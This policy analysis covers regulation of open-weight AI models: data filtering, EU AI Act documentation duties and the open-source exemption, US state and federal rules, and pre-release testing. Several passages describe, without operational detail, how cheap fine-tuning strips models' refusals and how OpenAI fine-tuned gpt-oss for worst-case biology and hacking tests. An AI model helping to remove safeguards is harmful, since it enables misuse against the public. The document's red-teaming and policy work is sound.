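Filtering works best when a harm depends on precise knowledge that appears in a small part of the training data. This is true of much of the biology relevant to weapons. A model cannot easily infer the details of a laboratory procedure from novels and news reports, and most users never need them.

Filtering training data is less reliable against toxic language, because a model can insult people using ordinary words and needs very little training to learn how. O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose developers had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Other researchers had found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to trick, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with abuse to recognise and reject it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect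 that filtering has these limits for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, but not for scientific facts. Rathi and Radford's experiments support the distinction, since their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data has worked better for whole fields of science or engineering than for niche topics within them. If a developer removes one narrow topic but leaves the rest of the field, the model may be able to work out part of the missing material. Removing the whole field gives better protection, but it also takes away knowledge that students, doctors and researchers could use.

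Cybersecurity is harder still, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A programmer repairing a flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it. The ability to find flaws also comes from general programming skill, which is one of the main reasons people buy or download these models. A developer could leave malicious code out of the training data, but a filter broad enough to prevent hacking would probably ruin the model for software work. Casper and colleagues treat filtering for such dual-use abilities as an open question.

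For an image generator like the one in release C, the company could exclude sexual images from the training data, and it should certainly exclude child sexual abuse material. Lawful pornography is easy to find, however, so someone who wanted to teach the model nudity would hardly be slowed by a lack of data, as a weapon-maker might be. All the experiments described above used language or biological models, and their results may not carry over to images.

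### What regulators can ask for now

A regulator could reasonably require developers of capable open-weight models to filter their training data for a short list of named hazards, starting with biological and chemical weapons. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. Any company that can train a leading model can afford that, though filtering mistakes also remove useful knowledge. A general duty to remove "harmful" data would be much harder to apply, because developers would have to guess which subjects it covered and might remove too much.

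Developers should also have to disclose how they filtered their training data. A useful account would give the subjects filtered, the method, the share of data removed and the effect on the model's knowledge of neighbouring fields. It should not include the removed documents, which would give attackers the dataset they need. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their removed documents for this reason.

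The most useful disclosure would describe the attacks the developer tried, including how much fine-tuning the testers did, on what data and at what cost, and which abilities came back. It should also say whether the testers gave the model relevant documents and whether an outside team repeated the tests. A regulator could then tell a safeguard that fails after $50 of computing from one that fails only after an attacker has built an expensive dataset. Setting a pass mark, such as withstanding 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, would be premature because researchers have no standard set of attacks, and developers could train their models to withstand the official test and little else.

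Nobody can make a model's weights tamper-proof. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that it is not yet clear whether developers can make this difficult enough to matter. If a law required weights to be tamper-proof before release, no developer could lawfully publish a model that the law covered. A government might decide that some models are dangerous enough to ban their release, but it should then do so openly rather than through a technical standard that no model can meet.

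## What developers must document, and the open-source exemption

Outsiders can rarely check how a developer filtered its training data or tested its safeguards, so they depend on what the developer writes down. Documentation also has an advantage over a filter because it remains after a user deletes the filter. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, but it exempts many open-weight developers from about half of the work. Its weakness is that a developer can comply with most of it while writing very little about safeguards.

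### The four duties in Article 53

The amended *Article 53*, published on the European Commission's AI Act website, requires developers to keep a technical file for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The technical file is confidential. The provider keeps it up to date and gives it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents. DATUREX's *Annex XI*, a reproduction of the official text, starts with a general description of the model: its tasks, the systems it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date and method, the architecture, the number of parameters (weights), the input and output formats, and the licence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds the training process,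 the data used for training and testing, the computing resources and the energy consumption. Article 53 also requires the results of the model's evaluation.

The opening words of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* tie the level of detail to "the size and risk profile of the model", so a small image generator needs less detailed documentation than a leading chatbot. A further part of the annex applies only to models with systemic risk, according to the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

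The information for companies that build on the model has a more practical purpose. In release B, a business that puts the image generator into a photo app has to know what the model can and cannot do, and it has legal duties of its own. Without waiting for a request, the provider must give it the acceptable use policy, technical specifications, integration instructions, and the type and origin of the training data, though the provider may protect trade secrets. *Annex XII*, which lists the minimum contents, also covers how the model interacts with external software. A runtime filter is such software, so the app maker could reasonably expect to learn whether the generator comes with one and how to connect it. The annex does not require the provider to explain what the generator does without the filter.

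EU law lets copyright holders opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. A provider must have a copyright policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs.

The public summary of training content follows a template that the AI Office issued in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself, the model and the types of data. The second lists the data sources, including public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. The third covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. For scraped material, the provider must name the top 10% of web domains by the amount of data collected, according to the news site PYMNTS. A provider that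 keeps training a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

Open Future, a think tank that had proposed a stricter template, criticises the official one in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures. The AI Office will check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but not whether the provider used a particular work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. A photographer may learn from a summary that a developer scraped a certain website, but she would still have to prove in court that the developer copied her pictures.

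For an image generator, the entry on illegal content matters most. It is the natural place for a developer to state that it removed child sexual abuse material from the training data. Removing this material is a safeguard that remains in the weights after release.

### How the exemption works

Suppose the company behind release C wants to use the open-source exemption. It has to answer four questions.

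1. Is the generator a general-purpose model? If not, Article 53 does not apply and the company needs no exemption.
2. Does the model have systemic risk? If so, the company cannot use the exemption, whatever its licence says.
3. Does the licence let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model freely?
4. Has the company published the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model?

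A company whose model qualifies for the open-source exemption does not have to prepare the technical file or the information for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines explain that publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright.

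| Duty | Who receives the information | Open-weight model that meets the conditions | Same model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Exempt | Required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy | No fixed recipient | Required | Required |
| Summary of training content | The public | Required | Required |

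The published usage information partly replaces what the developer no longer has to supply. It must cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the tools and instructions for building it into a product. A business that downloads the generator therefore gets much of the information that release B's customers get.

The authorities lose more from the exemption, because an exempt developer does not have to keep a file on how it trained and tested the model or on the results. Outside researchers can run their own tests on the weights, but they cannot see what the developer already knew. If the developer had found that $50 of fine-tuning restored a dangerous ability, Article 53 would not require it to write this down. Exempt developers must still cooperate with the Commission, so officials can ask questions, but they would have no standard file to request.

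The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models must prepare all four documents, and must also test the models and reduce their risks.

### Payment and non-commercial licences

A developer loses the exemption by charging for access, which the European Commission interprets broadly. Charging includes offering a licence that is free for academics but not for businesses, requiring a support contract, and making the model available only through the developer's own website if the site charges for access or shows paid advertisements. The developer may sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the free model remains fully usable without them.

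Collecting personal data can count as payment too, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security and makes no commercial gain from it. Developers may verify who downloads a model for safety reasons, provided they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A download form that asks for an email address would be acceptable if the developer used the addresses only to warn people of security problems. If the sales team used them as well, the developer could lose the exemption.

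Black Forest Labs cannot use the open-source exemption for FLUX.2 [dev] because a non-commercial licence does not qualify, even if the model is free. The licence's filter clause might also disqualify it, but that question matters only for a developer who copies the clause into an otherwise open licence.

### Whether a filter clause could cost a developer the exemption

The European Commission's guidelines contain two passages on licence restrictions that are hard to reconcile. In the passage on use, the Commission writes that the licence should impose no restrictions except requirements to credit the author and to pass the model on under the same or comparable terms. A later passage allows proportionate safety terms that restrict use in "applications or domains" where the risk is significant. Neither passage mentions filters.

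A release has a good chance of keeping the open-source exemption if its licence restricts use only narrowly. The licence for release C could require anyone who offers the generator to the public to block child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people who have not consented. This clause covers only grave harms in a single application, public image services. It applies equally to everyone and lets each service choose its own filter.

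The Black Forest Labs clause, which requires a filter or a review of the output, is more doubtful. It applies both to a hobbyist making landscapes and to a company running a public website, so it looks more like a general condition for using the model than a restriction on use in a risky area. It is also harder to defend as a safety term because it covers content that infringes copyright or similar rights, although a lawyer could reply that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property.

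A license that bans removing safeguards from the weights would probably not qualify for the open-source exemption. The guidelines define modification as the right to alter the model freely, without payment or other restrictions, and their passage on safety terms allows limits only on use. A ban on fine-tuning away the model's refusals restricts modification. A license that required users to buy the developer's own filter would also not qualify, because that amounts to charging for the model.

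Developers cannot be certain of any of this, because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative answer. The Commission will, however, base its enforcement on the guidelines. The stakes are fairly low, since a developer that loses the exemption has to write two sets of documents and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative. A large company that believes a broad filter clause protects people should keep the clause and write the documents. For a volunteer project, the paperwork could be a good reason to drop the clause.

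### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than one third of the compute used to train the original.

For many language models, the guidelines give a simple estimate:

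compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. One example is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text.

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- One third of that: 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens: 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

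The fine-tuning is 500,000 times below the threshold. Since the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, only the token counts need comparing. The modifier would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider, and removing refusals takes far fewer. Even the long attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which used about 300 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion, was roughly 600 times below the one-third threshold.

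If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines use a fixed threshold of one third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for an ordinary general-purpose model. This is much stricter in the example, where the modifier would become a provider after training on about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would still take only about 1/8,000 of the threshold compute.

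Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a "regulatory blind spot" because the most dangerous modifications need almost no computing power. He cites an experiment by Qi and others that compromised a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20. That model was closed, so the problem also affects hosted services that let customers fine-tune. For these services, however, the guidelines suggest that control over the weights may help decide who counts as the modifier. If a customer fine-tunes a model that stays on the developer's servers, the Commission could treat the developer as the modifier.

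The word "indicative" leaves some room to treat modifiers below the one-third threshold as providers. Someone who removes the safeguards of a highly capable model arguably changes its systemic risk significantly, which is part of the underlying criterion. But the European Commission's FAQ describes the one-third test as the specific circumstance in which modifiers become providers, and it presents the high threshold as a way to keep most of them from becoming providers. A modifier below the threshold who read the FAQ would not expect to count as a provider.

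A lower threshold would do little good. A modifier who becomes a provider only has to document the modification, so the person in the example would owe a copyright policy and a public summary of the 10 million tokens of fine-tuning data. Those documents would not restore the model's refusals, and an anonymous uploader would probably ignore the requirement. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts would face the same paperwork. Other duties can still apply to people who modify models, depending on what they do with the modified model.

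One reason the Commission gives for the threshold in its guidelines is that the original developer of a model with systemic risk cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change that risk. But the developer can easily foresee that someone will remove the model's refusals with a few minutes of fine-tuning, so it should expect to account for this in its own risk assessment.

### What open-weight developers disclose

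The companies behind some of the most influential open models disclose relatively little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they reveal about their main models, from the training data to the effects after release. Among the developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

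The average for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Part of the fall may be because the new edition changed the indicators and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. A missing compute figure is a practical problem under the AI Act because modifiers need it for the one-third test.

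Many less prominent models have no proper description. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, in which Liang and others found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, the customary page on a model's purpose, training and limits. The existing cards varied widely in structure and content.

The summaries of training content are the best evidence of compliance with Article 53, because open-source developers must publish them too. In January 2026, almost six months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries, all from smaller organisations, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also assessed a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but did not mention the Act.

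The researchers checked each summary against up to 242 points, gave more weight to the important ones, and scored transparency and usefulness separately. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the template's question about data from public websites by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

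The prospect of fines seems to have led developers to publish more summaries. On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported a sharp rise in their number. The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, judged most of them mediocre and hard to find. Many developers named Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, without saying which version they used. No provider listed the specific websites it had crawled, though the template asks for them. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

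AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries and also names 46 models that appear to need one but have none. The lab gives its top grades to small developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, and gives DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. It could not find a summary for OpenAI's gpt-oss or for FLUX.2 [dev], although Black Forest Labs has published one for its newer FLUX.3. Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, which make some of the leading open models, are in neither group, so the list does not show whether they have complied.

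These grades measure how fully and clearly a developer filled in the template, not whether the answers are true. They also favour models whose training data is easy to describe. Bria AI trained its image generator only on licensed data, so it had little to disclose and scored well. A developer that scraped much of the web has more to explain and more reason to be vague, since a detailed list could help copyright holders sue.

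### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 53 has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not punish anyone for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use these powers where discussions are not enough.

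The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission wrote to developers that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. A company that does not answer can get a second request and then a fine for failing to reply.

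The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell how many release open weights. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and an open letter urging the EU to use its full powers. It did not report any Commission fines.

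Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, which would include open models such as DeepSeek R1. The European Commission does not expect providers to retrain old models where that is impossible, or to recover lost information about training data where that would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify such gaps.

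These powers work about as well for enforcing documentation duties against an open-weight developer as against any other. The Commission can fine a company for a missing summary, and the company can still publish one years after the release. An order to withdraw the model would achieve less, because existing copies would keep working.

### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems or services to post high-level summaries of the datasets they used. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares this requirement with the AI Act's training summary and traces both partly to academics who called for the equivalent of nutrition labels for AI.

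As enacted in 2024, California's AB 2013 also covers people who substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning that materially changes its functionality or performance. Unlike the EU law, it sets no compute threshold for them. Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals and offers the result to Californians could therefore have to provide a summary of the fine-tuning data, even though they would be far below the EU's threshold. The summary would not have to mention that the refusals had been removed.

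### What to document about safeguards

A business choosing an image generator wants to know which safeguards it has, which of them can be removed, and how the generator behaves without them. The business can't reliably learn this from California's summary or the EU's four documents, though a short table could provide a useful answer for release C.

| Safeguard | Can a user remove it? | What the developer should report |
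|---|---|---|
| Filter program supplied with the weights | Yes, by deleting it | Whether the standard installation turns it on, and how many harmful requests succeed with and without it |
| Refusal training | Yes, by fine-tuning | How much fine-tuning the testers needed, and what the model produced afterwards |
| Removal of sexual images from the training data | Partly, by training on new images | How well the model makes such images before and after that training |
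| Licence terms on use | Users can ignore them | Which uses the terms forbid, and how the developer looks for breaches |

The test results without safeguards are the most important. A developer usually tests a model in the form it recommends, with the filter on and the refusals intact. Those results describe release A fairly well but are a poor guide to release C, where some people will run the generator without the filter or the refusals. For release B, the company should list which filters customers can switch off and which always stay on, and say whether it still monitors an account after a customer switches one off. It should also test the generator at the least restrictive setting it sells.

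Publishing these results might show bad actors which models are worth misusing. The developer can reduce this risk by publishing success rates but withholding the harmful prompts and fine-tuning data. Withholding the rates for a downloadable model would do very little to prevent misuse, because anyone can delete the filter and test the model themselves. It would mostly keep the information from businesses and schools that had planned to rely on it.

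The Commission can amend Annexes XI and XII to require this information, but the change would not apply to open-weight developers who are exempt from both. It would be better to include it in the usage information that those developers must publish. Under the guidelines, usage information should already cover a model's capabilities and limitations, and may include the right configuration for its intended uses. A safeguard that any user can delete is a limitation in the ordinary sense. The Commission could state this when it next revises the guidelines, without waiting for lawmakers to amend the Act, though a developer could challenge that reading in court.

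## Testing and reporting duties for the most capable models

Developers cannot recall published weights, so they need to run safety tests before release, while they can still change or withhold the model. According to Recital 112 of the AI Act, early notice to the authorities is particularly valuable for models that a company plans to release openly, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

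The developer also needs to know what the model can do once someone has deleted the filter, trained away the refusals and added specialised knowledge. Its estimate should include a margin for error, since people will keep finding better ways to use the same weights for years.

### Testing a model after harmful fine-tuning

In worst-case testing, the developer fine-tunes a copy of its own model to be as dangerous as possible before anyone else can. It then measures how dangerous the copy is and compares it with what people can already get elsewhere.

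OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They played the part of a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power, and first trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, rewarding successful answers. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

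The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, in both fields. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and concluded that it might add slightly to the biological abilities available from open models but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the weights.

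OpenAI could supervise the use of o3 but not of downloaded copies of gpt-oss, which weakens the comparison between them. A slightly weaker model without supervision could be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one with it. The argument for release therefore depends on o3 being too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards, and OpenAI made that judgment using its own scale. The comparison with other open models is better evidence of marginal risk, but it covers only models available in August 2025.

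OpenAI had outside experts review its method, but the company still trained the model, chose the attacks and made the final decision. An outside team would find the experiment hard to repeat without the harmful training data, which OpenAI has good reason to keep private. The study also covered only two fields and did not examine fraud or harassment, for which a model needs much less expertise.

OpenAI relied on the same results when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, the downloadable filter, in October 2025. It did not repeat the attack, because it had made the filter from gpt-oss without adding data on biology or hacking. That was reasonable, since an attacker could already start from gpt-oss itself, but the same reasoning would not justify skipping the test on a new model with new abilities.

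The law limits worst-case testing of image generators. The company behind release C could remove the filter, fine-tune the model on lawful nude pictures and test how easily it then produced sexual images of a consenting adult. In most countries, it could not lawfully run the equivalent test for child sexual abuse material. It would have to rely on a careful check of the training data and on indirect evidence, such as whether the model can depict children and, separately, nudity.

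Governments can test open models too, but usually only after release. The British and American testers of Kimi K3 could warn network defenders but could not recall the weights.

### Staged release

A developer can also give access to a model in stages and look for problems after each one. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a version with 124 million weights in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model of 1.5 billion weights in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

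Today a developer would more likely offer a new model through its own service for some months before publishing the weights. During that time it can block abusive accounts, fix faults and still cancel the release of the weights. If the service lets vetted researchers fine-tune the model, they can look for dangers that appear only after fine-tuning.

However, a trial on a hosted service can be misleading when it turns up little abuse. People who plan something illegal have good reason to avoid a service that keeps their prompts, so the developer may see little abuse until the weights are public. The trial is better at revealing faults that affect ordinary users. It also delays the release in a market where the leading open model may stay ahead for only a few months, so a company under pressure will be tempted to treat the last stage as a formality.

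### What Article 55 and the EU's code require

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to all general-purpose models with systemic risk, even those released under an open-source licence. Providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also keep the model secure and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

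The Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is an imperfect guide to a model's capabilities. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of its training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, although R1 was close to the best models of its time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older and weaker open model, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users, but it has to notice the model first, and by then the weights may be public.

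The Safety and Security chapter of the 2025 code of practice sets out a procedure for meeting Article 55. A company that signs the code writes a framework for managing risk and, for each model, examines at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and explains the decision in a report to the AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. After release, it monitors how people use the model and reports incidents.

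The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French open-weight developer Mistral signed in 2025. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused.

Most of the chapter applies equally to open and closed models, but several provisions have different effects once the weights are public.

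- **Evaluation.** Testers should draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic wrongdoer could, and the code lists fine-tuning among the techniques. Anyone can fine-tune release C, so a test that left the weights unchanged would be hard to defend.
- **Mitigation.** Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. Refusal training could hardly meet this standard for a dangerous open-weight model, because it is so cheap to undo.
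- **Staged release.** The code gives holding back the weights at first as an example of a safeguard.
- **Security.** The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the company publishes them. It does not apply at all to a model that is less capable than one people can already download.

The mitigation provision is the most demanding for an open-weight developer. If a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer has to show that its safeguards will last, which is difficult with current methods. A model that is not dangerous even after harmful fine-tuning does not need durable safeguards. The developer uses worst-case testing to find out which case applies.

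Monitoring is harder without usage records, but the code suggests some other sources, such as software repositories, public forums and social media. The developer of release C could search Hugging Face for altered copies of its model, as 10a Labs did for thousands of others, but it would not find private copies.

Incident reporting has the same weakness. Under the code, a company has two days to make a first report if its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Separate rules cover incidents in high-risk systems. The host of a model may find the cause in its logs, but the developer of a downloaded model may first hear of the incident from a journalist and may never learn whether its model was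 involved.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York rely more on public disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. It places more extensive duties on developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must publish a shorter report without these summaries.

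SB 53 applies to open weights because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available to others to modify or copy. But it sets no minimum test result and does not specify worst-case testing, so a company could comply by publishing and following a framework that does not address fine-tuning. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply to a company that presented easily removed refusal behavior as lasting protection, though no court has settled the point.

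The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sexual deepfakes fall outside that definition, however many people they harm.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The version they had passed that June would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law resembles California's and drops that ban, which would have mattered most for open weights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

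| | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
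| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The state deadlines start when the developer discovers or identifies an incident, so New York's 72-hour limit has little effect on a company that cannot see how people use its model. One type of incident under SB 53, unauthorised access to the weights that leads to death or injury, cannot happen with weights the company has released to everyone.

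The federal government may override both laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order calling for a single national approach. The order cited concerns that differing state laws would raise costs and slow innovation, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026) reported that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to limit the states' power to regulate AI. Neither action repeals a state law, so developers must follow SB 53, and prepare for the RAISE Act, unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

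### The US order on voluntary review

The federal government has its own procedure for testing models before release. President Trump established it on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

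The order left the details to a framework, which officials finished in early August and presented to companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. At the 4 August meeting, officials told companies that they were considering whether to add open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*).

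The White House has not published the framework, so all of this comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers. A policy director at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but no good reason to hide how the programme works.

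Secrecy is a particular problem for smaller developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the framework. If officials extend the framework to open models, those developers will have to learn rules that their largest competitors have already read.

Exempting open models reverses the usual argument for testing before release. The government has agreed time to examine closed models in advance, even though their developers could withdraw them later, but it has none for open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The exemption fits earlier policy, since the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for encouraging open-weight models.

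Reviewing the best closed models can also be defended on practical grounds. Open models trail closed ones by several months, so the review gives officials early warning of what people will soon be able to download, and time to strengthen computer networks. It does not show whether a particular open model has lasting safeguards, and it would no longer give early warning if an open model took the lead.

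A voluntary review was always unlikely to cover the leading Chinese open models. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework depends on companies that want to stay in the US government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps even among American companies if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. The order's benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, which leaves out biology.

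### Whether voluntary testing has become licensing

Critics of the framework doubt that closed developers can really refuse. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June, ten days after the order, to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad launch.

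The Center, a liberal think tank, concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only and that a president could use it to reward friends or punish critics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls it a de facto system of involuntary licensing or preapproval. The legal basis for openly requiring approval looks weak. A commentary in Just Security points out that the administration would need either a new law from Congress or authority from an existing statute, and that the order does not invoke such a statute.

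This sort of pressure works best on hosted models like Fable, since a withdrawal order does not affect copies people have already downloaded. A government that wants to control open models therefore has to act before release, which is why open-weight developers worry about any compulsory test.

### The dispute of July 2026

The argument over open weights became public in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes its own open models, organised a letter defending open weights. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but joined within days, while Anthropic did not sign.

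In its reply, Anthropic said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. It argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop the terrorists and criminals it worries about, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate US companies. It proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, covering cyber, biological and alignment risks (the risk that a model does not behave as its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

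Anthropic agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen some competition and give customers more control. It rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

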